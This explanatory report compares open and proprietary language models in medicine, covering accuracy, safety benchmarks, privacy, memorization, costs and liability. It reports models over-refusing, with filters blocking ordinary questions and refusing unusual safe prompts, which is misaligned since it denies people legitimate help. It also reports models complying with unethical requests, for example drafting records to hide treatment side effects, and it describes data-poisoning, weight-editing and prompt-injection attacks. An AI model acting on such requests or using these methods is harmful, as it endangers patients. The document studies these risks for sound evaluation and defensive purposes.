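The comparison also favors the software because its lessons came from other patients at the same hospital with the same four diseases. On a separate set of 400 patients, DxEvolve improved accuracy by 11.2% on average over the original step-by-step procedure and by 9.1% over a version of itself without the lessons, so they accounted for most of the improvement. Some of this benefit carried over to 293 patients at a Chinese military hospital, where accuracy on the shared diseases rose by 10.2%. About half of that gain came from the lessons.

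Ren and colleagues ran every model on local machines to protect patient privacy, so their results don't show how proprietary services would do on these cases either. MedGemma and Clinical Camel could not follow the procedure for requesting tests, which repeats a finding from 2024, so Ren and colleagues could test them only with all the information supplied. MedGemma had a high MedQA score but was not prepared for a task in which it had to decide what to ask for next.

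### When the public asks the questions

Patients decide what to tell a model and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each person read one or two of ten invented scenarios about symptoms they might have at home. They then chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

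The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. They chose GPT-4o for its many users, Llama 3 for its open weights, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

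| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | n/a |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | n/a |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | n/a |
| Relevant conditions in the user's final answer (average, 95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

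In every model group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of the three model groups combined. No model group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right level of care, and the overall success rate was 43%.

Open and proprietary models differed much less once people were involved. GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points in choosing the right level of care when each model worked alone. The published test results imply that the groups using each model finished within about 2 points of the control group, and so within about 4 points of each other. The two groups' intervals for the number of relevant conditions also overlap, from 0.42 to 0.50. A small difference could still exist, because a trial would need about 4,300 responses per model, seven times as many as this one had, to have an 80%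 chance of detecting a 3-point gap in the choice of care.

Much of the loss came from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user supplied more later. Users also struggled to pick out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final lists.

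The replies were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

MedQA scores did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Tests with simulated patients were not much better predictors. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and it had difficulty with different scenarios than they did.

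That last result is a reason for caution about KMed-31B and Baichuan-M2, which were trained with simulated patients. These models may have learned to ask better questions, which would have helped in many of the trial's conversations. But real people may ignore or misunderstand questions much more often than simulated patients trained on written text do.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better. The participants were not ill, and all ten scenarios involved common conditions. Neither this trial nor the two studies of Boston records followed patients whose care a model had influenced, so they can't show whether patients would be healthier with an open or a proprietary model.

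## Which kind of model gives more harmful answers?

Medical models look riskier than general ones because some answer most dangerous requests unsafely and, as a group, they appear to invent more facts. Whether a model is open or proprietary seems to matter less. When doctors judged the advice of 31 models on 100 real cases, two open-weight general models did about as well as the best proprietary ones.

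An answer can be harmful in three ways. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient with chest pain. The model gives dangerous advice if it recommends rest and leaves out an urgent ECG. It hallucinates if it mentions a normal ECG that isn't in the record. It complies with a request any clinician should refuse if it later helps the doctor alter the record to hide the missed test. Researchers mostly test for these failures separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

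### Advice that could injure a patient

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might consider, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three doctors rated the benefit and harm of each action, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

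A model could make a severe error by recommending a dangerous action or by leaving out a necessary one. For a simple urinary infection, for example, an opioid for the pain would be an error of commission, and failing to suggest an antibiotic would be an error of omission. The group reported how often this happened as the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share of cases with at least one severe error)

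The best model made severe errors in 8.7% of cases (a score of 11.5) and the worst in 22.2% (a score of 4.5). The top five models were too close to rank. Three were proprietary: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA 1.0, a medical system that looks up clinical references. The other two, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, were open-weight general models.

The worst models were also proprietary. OpenAI's o4 mini and GPT-4o mini each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 12 to 15 for the best models. The group also scored an imaginary model that only reassures the patient. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than either OpenAI model, but they affected 28.6% of cases, more than for any real model.

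Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. OpenAI's models tended to avoid doubtful recommendations but also missed more of the necessary ones. Prompting GPT-5 to recommend more raised its safety score, but the same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely. A model that recommends less may therefore seem careful while omitting a test that the patient needs.

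Models' scores on the MedQA exam had no significant correlation with their safety. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) had already reported that models were improving faster in accuracy than in safety.

Ten internists also worked through 30 of the cases, with internet search but no AI tools. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than they did on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The highest-scoring setup combined both kinds of model. The open-weight Llama 4 Scout wrote the advice, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA 1.0 each reviewed and revised it.

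The study is limited because the doctors rated potential harm rather than what happened to patients, and because the questions came from outpatient care, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward. Eight language models, four of them OpenAI's, had suggested the actions that the doctors rated. That could have favoured models that tend to suggest similar actions, but OpenAI's models evidently still did poorly.

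The NOHARM study focused on general models from the large AI companies and on commercial medical systems, so it provides little evidence about models like MedGemma. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared a newer version, MedGemma 1.5 4B, with a general model of the same size. Each model answered each of 50 health questions and 50 medication questions ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness and safety.

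| Model | Health questions | Medication questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (open, medical) | 0.452 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open) | 0.460 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.565 | 0.600 |
| Gemma 3 12B (open) | 0.580 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (proprietary) | 0.733 | 0.760 |

Medical training made no detectable difference. GPT-4.1-nano had a sizeable lead on the health questions, but its lead over Gemma 3 12B on the medication questions could easily be due to chance. A low score may reflect incomplete answers as well as dangerous ones, because the score combines both.

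### Invented facts

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) counted any misleading medical content as hallucination. They tested general and medical models on Med-HALT, a public hallucination test, with and without aids such as web search. Doctors also checked models' answers about cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. In one answer, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the emergency department's findings.

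On Med-HALT, the newer general models usually resisted hallucination well even before step-by-step reasoning or search was added. These models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek R1, so the difference was not simply between open and proprietary models. Older models and medical models often resisted hallucination poorly without step-by-step reasoning or search. Both methods reduced hallucinations, but a worrying number remained.

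*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that the median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. These figures probably come from a later version of Kim and colleagues' study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The medical models scored 3.5 points higher on general performance, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper attributes their higher rate of hallucination to training on narrow clinical text, which teaches a model strong patterns that it then uses to fill gaps.

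The models' age is another possible explanation. The medical models Kim and colleagues tested included MEDITRON and MedAlpaca, both from 2023, while the leading general models were from late 2024 and 2025. Comparing a medical model with its own base avoids this problem. In the LongHealth test, OpenBioLLM 70B was much worse than its base, Llama 3 70B, at detecting that a record lacked the answer. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that medical training can make a model more likely to invent an answer.

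### Requests a clinician should refuse

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. One is for ways to manipulate a patient's emotions to get consent for unnecessary surgery. GPT-4 wrote half of the requests and Llama 2 wrote the rest. The dataset is split into 900 requests for testing and 900 for training.

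The group compared six medical models with versions of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to chat and refuse harmful requests. GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows how much higher the medical models' average scores were.

| Medical model | Requests by GPT-4 | Requests by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | +1.66 | +0.81 |
| MedAlpaca 13B | +1.67 | +1.06 |
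| MEDITRON 7B | +1.97 | +1.10 |
| MEDITRON 70B | +0.87 | +0.65 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | +1.59 | +0.67 |
| Med42 70B | +1.39 | +0.35 |

All six medical models complied more with harmful requests than the chat models did. The gap was wider on the requests written by GPT-4, which contained more medical jargon. Clinical Camel, for instance, listed ways to word a patient's record so that regulators would overlook the side effects of an experimental treatment.

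The comparison can't show that medical training made the models less safe, although the results are often read that way. MEDITRON, Clinical Camel and Med42 were built on the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. Han and colleagues did show that developers were releasing medical models without adding safety training. Some of the requests weren't dangerous. For example, one asked for humorous comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters, and Med42 compared a feverish patient to a superhero.

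The group reduced the problem fairly easily by fine-tuning MEDITRON 7B and both MedAlpaca models on the other 900 requests, each paired with a polite refusal. The models then complied much less often, and their medical exam scores held up. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the result doesn't show whether the retrained models still answer legitimate questions that sound alarming.

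In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on newer models. Their MedHarm benchmark has 1,100 dangerous requests in ten categories, including poisoning, overdoses and drug-facilitated assault. About 40% of the requests use a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe and whether it gave concrete instructions that someone could use to cause harm.

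| Model | Kind | Unsafe answers | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | proprietary | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | proprietary | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open, general | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | open, general | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | open, general | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | open, general | 38.9% | 31.7% |
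| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical Finetuned | open, medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | open, medical | 22.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | open, medical | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | open, medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | open, medical | 61.8% | 53.5% |

The proprietary models did better on average, but most of the open models were far smaller. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is very large, fell between GPT-5.5 and Grok. Li and colleagues counted it as closed because they used it through its maker's service, although its weights are public. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.5.

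Medical models based on Llama 3.1 ranged from 4.8% to 61.2%. The medical version of Qwen 2.5 was only about 2 points worse than the general one. So a hospital can't assume that a medical model has either kept or lost the safety of the general model it's based on.

### Why further training can weaken refusals

Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after certain kinds of request. Further training changes the same weights. If every medical example pairs a question with a full, direct answer, each one makes direct answers a little more likely, and none reinforces refusal. A dangerous question that resembles an ordinary one about doses may then also get a direct answer. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that this can happen even when the examples contain nothing malicious.

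Further general training can also make a model less safe. In the MedHarm tests, it raised the share of requests that received unsafe answers from 1.6% to 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.7% to 26.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The consequences may be worse in medicine, because a model with more knowledge of pharmacology can give more precise instructions.

But this effect probably doesn't explain the highest scores in the table. OpenBioLLM 8B was made from raw Llama 3, which never had Meta's safety training, and its 61.8% reflects that. The medical version that scored 4.8% has "Instruct" in its name, which suggests that its developers started from the safety-trained model and that it kept most of that training. UltraMedical's name doesn't include the word. Anyone choosing a medical model should therefore check which version of the base model its developers used.

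In 2025, researchers found that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to medicine, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They had made the advice bad on purpose, so a few errors in a medical dataset may not have the same effect. The finding is still a good reason to check the answers in a training set, particularly if they come from online forums or another model.

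Developers can mix refusals into the medical training, as Han and colleagues' experiment suggests, or choose the medical examples more carefully. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* takes the second approach and tests the resulting models on HealthBench and PatientSafetyBench. PatientSafetyBench, which *MedRiskEval* (2025) introduced, has 466 patient questions that cover plainly harmful requests as well as risks such as overconfident diagnosis and health misinformation.

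### What KMed-31B's training improved

NAVER's results for KMed-31B show that medical training can also make a model harder to mislead. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 scored 9.61 and KMed-31B scored 30.75 on the adversarial conversations in HealthBench Professional, where physicians tried to draw out a bad answer. The score rose much less on the good-faith conversations, from 54.11 to 61.32. The published averages imply that the adversarial conversations accounted for over 60% of KMed-31B's total gain on the test.

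NAVER had no separate training stage for refusals, but its conversation training included checking requests for mistakes, and answers lost points for errors under the rubrics. That would help when, for example, a physician asks for a treatment plan based on a false claim about a drug. KMed-31B also got better at handling possible emergencies, with its score on that part of HealthBench Hard rising from 31.64 to 53.30. This is encouraging because many of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions.

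KMed-31B still needs much improvement on adversarial conversations, where it scores only half as high as on good-faith ones. These are rubric scores, so 30.75 doesn't mean that 31% of the answers were safe. Some of the gain also comes from longer answers. The breakdown covers only KMed-31B and Gemma 4, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT would do better on the same conversations.

### Proprietary safeguards fail too

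Supporters of open models can reply that proprietary safeguards also fail, and that outsiders can't inspect them. There is good evidence for the first point. In the MedHarm tests, Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of requests overall, but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons with a medical pretext, compared with an average of about 1.3% across the other nine categories. GPT-5.5 gave about 45 unsafe answers, while the older GPT-5.3 gave about two, so a hospital that switched to the newer model would have become less safe in this respect.

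ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies in a test cited by Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. They found that OpenEvidence, a service for physicians, tended to err towards caution. Chen et al. (2025), in *CARES*, tested models on more than 18,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Many leading models answered harmful requests after a slight rewording, and they also refused safe questions that were phrased unusually.

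A hospital can add a separate filter that screens questions before they reach the model. Li and colleagues tested four such filters on the dangerous requests in MedHarm and on 1,000 ordinary MedQA questions. Meta's small open filter, Llama Guard, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous requests but also 7.4% of the ordinary questions. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 0.2% of the ordinary questions but missed more than half of the dangerous requests.

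A false-alarm rate of 7.4% is a serious problem when dangerous requests are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 questions are dangerous, Llama Guard would block about 99 of those and about 7,400 ordinary ones, or 75 ordinary questions for every dangerous one. For example, it wrongly blocked a question about which drugs relieve breathlessness in dying patients.

Blocking a dangerous question can also be the wrong response, because someone who asks about a lethal overdose may be suicidal and need to hear where to get help. Without the filter, Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2 out of 100 for giving safe and useful guidance in place of the harmful details. Adding the filter cut the score to 1.3, because most people then got no guidance.

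Easier inspection is only partly an argument for open models. A hospital that uses a proprietary service usually can't tell whether the model or a hidden filter refused a request, or whether the company has since changed either one. With an open-weight model, the hospital can choose its own filter and repeat safety tests on weights it knows haven't changed. But it has to do that testing itself, and anyone else who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

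## What does running the model yourself change about privacy, stability and security?

A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep patient data in the building and use the same version for years. It also has to secure the system, notice the model's errors and decide when to replace it. Running the model will probably cost more than a proprietary service unless the hospital asks a great many questions. If the hospital trains the model on its own patients' notes, the model may repeat them to people who shouldn't see them.

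### What leaves the building

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient's rash could be a reaction to an HIV drug. With a proprietary service, the question goes to the company's computers, along with any part of the patient's record that the hospital's software attaches. With a local model, this information stays on a server in the hospital, except for any search terms the model sends to a web search tool. The hospital must protect any logs and backups the server keeps as carefully as the record itself.

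A hospital that rents an open model from a cloud provider loses this advantage and needs the same kind of contract as it would with OpenAI. It can still move the same weights to another provider, or in-house later.

In the US, that contract is a business associate agreement, in which the vendor accepts duties under HIPAA, the health privacy law. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) prohibits customers without one from using its services for identifiable patient data. Even with an agreement, OpenAI's *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (2026) allows hospital software to send patient data to its models only from an account with "zero data retention" or "modified abuse monitoring", and some of the approved services may still retain data. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* excludes third-party services and makes the customer solely responsible for matching replies to the right patients.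 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, doesn't cover a standard Enterprise plan until the account's main owner switches on the health-data settings and accepts the agreement.

The strongest models can come with weaker privacy terms. Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention for some models, including Claude Fable 5, even for customers with a health-data agreement, so a hospital that insists on zero retention can't use them. Anthropic also warns that a zero-retention agreement may not cover data that reaches other companies' websites during a web search. According to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI offers storage for data at rest in several regions, including the US, Europe and the UK. A hospital whose rules also restrict where data is processed would have to ask about that separately.

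A hospital can't inspect a vendor's systems to check whether the company keeps its promises about privacy and security. But a small clinic with no security staff may protect its own server badly, in which case a good contract with a competent vendor could be safer for patients.

Whether a hospital may use a proprietary model also depends on the data. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) used a secure version of GPT-5 to process identifiable patient notes under an arrangement approved for such data. The terms for the Boston emergency records in the 2024 study of abdominal pain forbade sending them to OpenAI.

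Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, examined research on information extraction, which turns free-text notes into structured fields such as a drug and its dose. They recommend using a local model to pick out and code the details, then a proprietary model to put them into the strict format that a record system needs.

They justify the proprietary step by saying that such models follow formats better and are often more accurate. GPT-4o, for example, found 88% of the errors that researchers had inserted into radiology reports, compared with 79% for Llama 3 70B and 73% for Mixtral 8x22B, though the open models took about 6 seconds per report and GPT-4o took 13. More recent evidence on formats is mixed. In the Bonn study of scan requests, a fixed format worsened GPT-5's performance but not that of the open models.

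The split protects privacy only if the local step removes identifying details first, because the text that the proprietary model formats is still sent outside the hospital. For simple extraction, a hospital may not need the proprietary model. Sugihara and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which Gemma 2 9B, running locally, reached an F1 of about 96.5% on heart ultrasound reports. It occasionally invented findings, so staff would still have to check its output.

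### When a model remembers its patients

An off-the-shelf local model can't retain one patient's details and repeat them to the next user, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning on patient notes does change them, so a fine-tuned model could repeat details from those notes.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. The model's first-choice diagnosis was then right in 54.8% of new cases, up from 48.6%. But when they tested it on the records it had trained on, its output contained 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, since the paper's invented example of a name is a doctor's signature on a report.

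Li and colleagues deliberately left in the training records the identifying details that hospitals normally remove, and they doubt that removing them would be enough. They read 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details. Most of the identifiers were not very revealing, since 23 gave only the patient's sex. The other details are harder to deal with because they included histories of drug and alcohol use, unusual treatments and deaths in the family, and a few such facts together could identify someone in a small town even without a name.

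Stopping the training early limits memorization but doesn't eliminate it. In a second model, Med-Llama-3 8B, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the records, when the rate of copying at least 30 tokens in a row was 7.5%. After ten passes, accuracy had fallen and the rate had risen to 11.6%. Later training on other material doesn't reliably erase memorized text either. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned MEDITRON 7B on exam questions, it could still reproduce most of the guideline passages it had memorized.

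The risk of a model revealing its training data is greatest when the model leaves the institution that trained it. Other groups can obtain Me-LLaMA 13B. When tested on hospital notes from its training data, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens at a rate of 15.3%, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. Although those notes contained no names, Me-LLaMA's user agreement looks like a sensible precaution.

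Ronaghi and colleagues asked what an outsider could learn about a particular patient. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices, then measured how well its output separated patients who had a sensitive diagnosis from those who didn't. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| What the outsider already knows | Abortion | HIV | Anxiety |
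|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age, sex and occupation | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the last visit | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

A billing clerk would know everything in the last row, and so might a relative who had seen an appointment reminder. To check whether the model was just guessing from age and sex, the researchers repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With the same information, the scores were 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, which puts the HIV score at chance level. The model had therefore learned these facts from the patients' own notes.

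The figures need some care. The scores count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis at all, which averaged about a third for abortion and for HIV. When the model did attribute an abortion to a patient in the last row, it was right 98% of the time, or about 49 times for each mistake. But half of the patients in that test had had an abortion, compared with about 8% of all those in the training data. At the same error rates, the ratio in the whole group would be

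49 × 8/92 ≈ 4 correct disclosures for each false one

or about 80% correct. That is still a serious breach, and the false disclosures could hurt people too.

The study is close to a worst case. Ronaghi and colleagues chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, kept the names in, and tested the model without instruction tuning. In the condition shown in the last row, more than a third of the text the model copied was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient didn't have. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025) reports a milder preliminary result, in which outsiders had only limited success in telling whether a patient's record had been in a model's training data. Even limited success could matter if all the records came from, say, an addiction clinic.

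A hospital that fine-tunes a proprietary model through the owner's service takes a similar risk, and the resulting model sits on the vendor's computers. With an open model, the hospital decides who can use it, but anyone who steals the weights can query the model for as long as they like. For many purposes, it is safer to leave the notes out of training and have the software look up the patient's record when a doctor asks. The hospital's usual rules on who may open which record can then apply.

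### Keeping the same model

A hospital that runs a local model and has saved the weights, software, settings and prompt can rerun a question if a doctor questions the answer two years later. With a proprietary service, the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. Sugihara and colleagues advise users to record the exact version and date, but the vendor decides how long a version stays available. An update can also make a model worse, as the MedHarm results for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 showed.

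Using identical weights doesn't guarantee identical answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much. Buskila set it to a low 0.2 and asked each model the same 100 questions ten times. Between 76% and 99% of the local models' answers had different wording, depending on the model and the question set. The figures for the proprietary GPT-4.1-nano were 94% on health questions and 88% on medication questions, so running a model locally made no clear difference at this setting.

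The meaning of the answers changed much less than their wording. Gemma 3 4B described afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, in ten different ways with nearly the same content. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, every model averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 across its ten answers. But this measure can miss important differences. The models' answers scored about 0.85 against the reference answers even though many were wrong or incomplete, so two answers could score high while giving different doses.

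A hospital can make a local model more repeatable by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random numbers it uses. Sugihara and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which small local models became nearly repeatable under controlled conditions. OpenAI's service still varied even when its label for the system configuration stayed the same, probably because a large service spreads its work across many machines whose timing the customer can't control.

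A model that gives repeatable answers can also repeat its mistakes. Over ten attempts, MedGemma 1.5 4B averaged a score of zero when asked which genes cause hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a bone disorder. It answered GNAS, but the correct genes are EXT1 and EXT2. A vendor might correct such an error in an update that its customers never notice. A frozen model keeps the error, and any outdated treatment advice, until someone at the hospital replaces it and repeats the safety tests.

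A hospital that waits too long to replace its model can miss a large gain in accuracy. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 67.5% on MedQA. Qwen 3.5 9B, released in March 2026 and only slightly larger, scored 91.9%. That 24-point improvement needed little extra memory.

### Poisoned data and altered weights

Someone who wants a model to give false medical advice could plant misinformation in the text that developers train it on. Alber and colleagues simulated this in a *Nature Medicine* study. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary on AHRQ PSNet, reports that even a small amount of false information produced harmful models. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, 0.001% of the training data was enough, and standard medical tests didn't reveal the damage.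 One part in 100,000 is far too little for a developer to find by reading samples.

Running a model locally doesn't protect a hospital from falsehoods the model learned in training, because the downloaded weights already contain them. Open and proprietary models are both exposed, since their developers train them on text from the web. Outsiders can search the training data of a fully open model, but they need some idea of what to look for. A vendor that finds a problem can repair its proprietary model for every customer at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version, which hospitals may not install.

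Open weights also let an attacker change the model after its release. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) shows that altering just 1.1% of a model's weights can insert false medical facts. The paper confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts. The altered model did as well as before on other medical tasks, so a hospital that tested it with the usual exam questions would probably see nothing wrong.

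Some people use unofficial copies of models. Buskila's reference for MedGemma, for example, points to an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that isn't Google's. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with that copy, but a hospital can guard against the risk by downloading the official file and comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer publishes. Any change to the file changes the checksum. Compressing a model also changes it, so a hospital that needs a smaller version should compress the official file itself instead of downloading someone else's compressed copy.

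Outsiders can't easily alter a proprietary model, since the company keeps the weights. If an intruder or a dishonest employee did alter them, the change could reach every customer, and customers couldn't use a checksum to detect it because they don't have the weights. The company's security team would have to notice the change, whereas a hospital that runs a local model relies on its own IT staff. In either case, the person most likely to catch a planted false fact is a doctor or pharmacist who already knows the right answer, and a patient who asks the model alone doesn't have that protection.

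Proprietary models can also be manipulated through the text they read, even though their weights are secret. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) found in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* that malicious text made commercial models give unsafe treatment advice in 94.4% of simulated trials. A local model that reads patients' messages or web pages needs testing for the same weakness.

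### What the hospital pays for

Sugihara and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which open models cost 5 to 29 times less per token than proprietary services. The gap between GPT-5.6 Luna, at $3.29 per thousand correct answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.32, is about tenfold. But the DeepSeek figure is a rental price, and a hosting company can spread the cost of its machines over many customers. A hospital with its own server pays for it even when nobody is using it.

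DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight it takes up 568 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of a server with eight H100 processors. Suppose that such a server, with its electricity and the staff to look after it, costs a hospital $150,000 a year (an invented figure). At 1,000 questions a day, that is about 41 cents per question. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 0.29 cents per question, counting right and wrong answers alike. The server would become cheaper only above

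$150,000 / $0.0029 ≈ 52 million questions a year

or about 140,000 a day, if it could keep up.

Real clinical requests are often longer than the exam questions, which used about 1,600 tokens each, including the answer. Longer requests favour the hospital's own server. At the same average rate, a request with 16,000 tokens of patient history would cost about 3 cents, and the server would pay for itself at about 14,000 requests a day. Sugihara and colleagues describe one benchmark whose researchers left out a leading proprietary model because testing it on inputs of that length would have cost about $8,515.

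Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that small open models can run on hardware a hospital already owns, in which case the main extra cost is staff time. Speed is then the limit. On Buskila's workstation, Llama 3.1 8B produced about 41 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one doctor who wants a short reply. But Qwen 3.5 9B, which did much better on exams, typically used more than 4,000 tokens to reason through a question. At the same speed, each answer would take over a minute and a half, or longer if several doctors asked at once.

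The cost of renting a model also depends heavily on how much it writes. MedGemma 27B cost $7.69 per thousand correct answers on multiple-choice questions. Without the answer options, it wrote far less and cost $1.23, compared with $2.24 for Luna and $0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A hospital should therefore base its cost estimate on the kinds of questions it will ask, and account for the wrong answers that staff have to catch.

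Sugihara and colleagues also see predictability as an advantage of owning the hardware. A vendor can raise its prices or end a service, while a hospital can plan its own spending on machines and maintenance years ahead. That plan holds as long as the hospital keeps the same model, but a better one may need a bigger server.

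## Who is responsible for checking an open or a proprietary model used in care?

Whoever turns a model into a clinical tool has to do most of the checking, whether the model is open or proprietary. A hospital that builds its own tool must test it, monitor it and deal with any harm. If a hospital buys a finished product, the vendor is responsible for much of that work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of these tools as medical devices, depending on what they do and who uses them. A tool that only gives doctors information to consider can fall outside the device rules, and then the FDA doesn't review it before use.

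### A hospital builds a tool on MedGemma 2

Suppose a hospital downloads MedGemma 2 and builds a question-answering tool for its doctors. A doctor asks what to try next for a patient with heart failure, and the tool lists options based on the patient's record and the relevant guideline. Mohta and Golden offer the model to developers as a basis for clinical tools, so the hospital is the developer. In a passage about medical images on a help page for the first MedGemma, Google wrote that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" and would probably need more fine-tuning.

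Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) apply to the first MedGemma. The hospital should check which terms come with the version it downloads. If MedGemma 2 has the same ones, the hospital accepts these conditions:

- Google supplies the model as is, and the hospital alone decides whether it is suitable.
- The hospital is responsible for the model's answers and for what people do with them.
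- The hospital must seek approval from health regulators "when applicable".
- The hospital must not use the model in a way that could make a regulator treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device.
- If the hospital's use of the model injures someone, the hospital must defend Google and cover its losses, unless the law forbids this.

The last condition could be expensive for the hospital. A harmed patient never agreed to Google's terms, so they could try to sue Google as well as the hospital. The hospital might then have to pay Google's legal fees and any damages awarded against Google.

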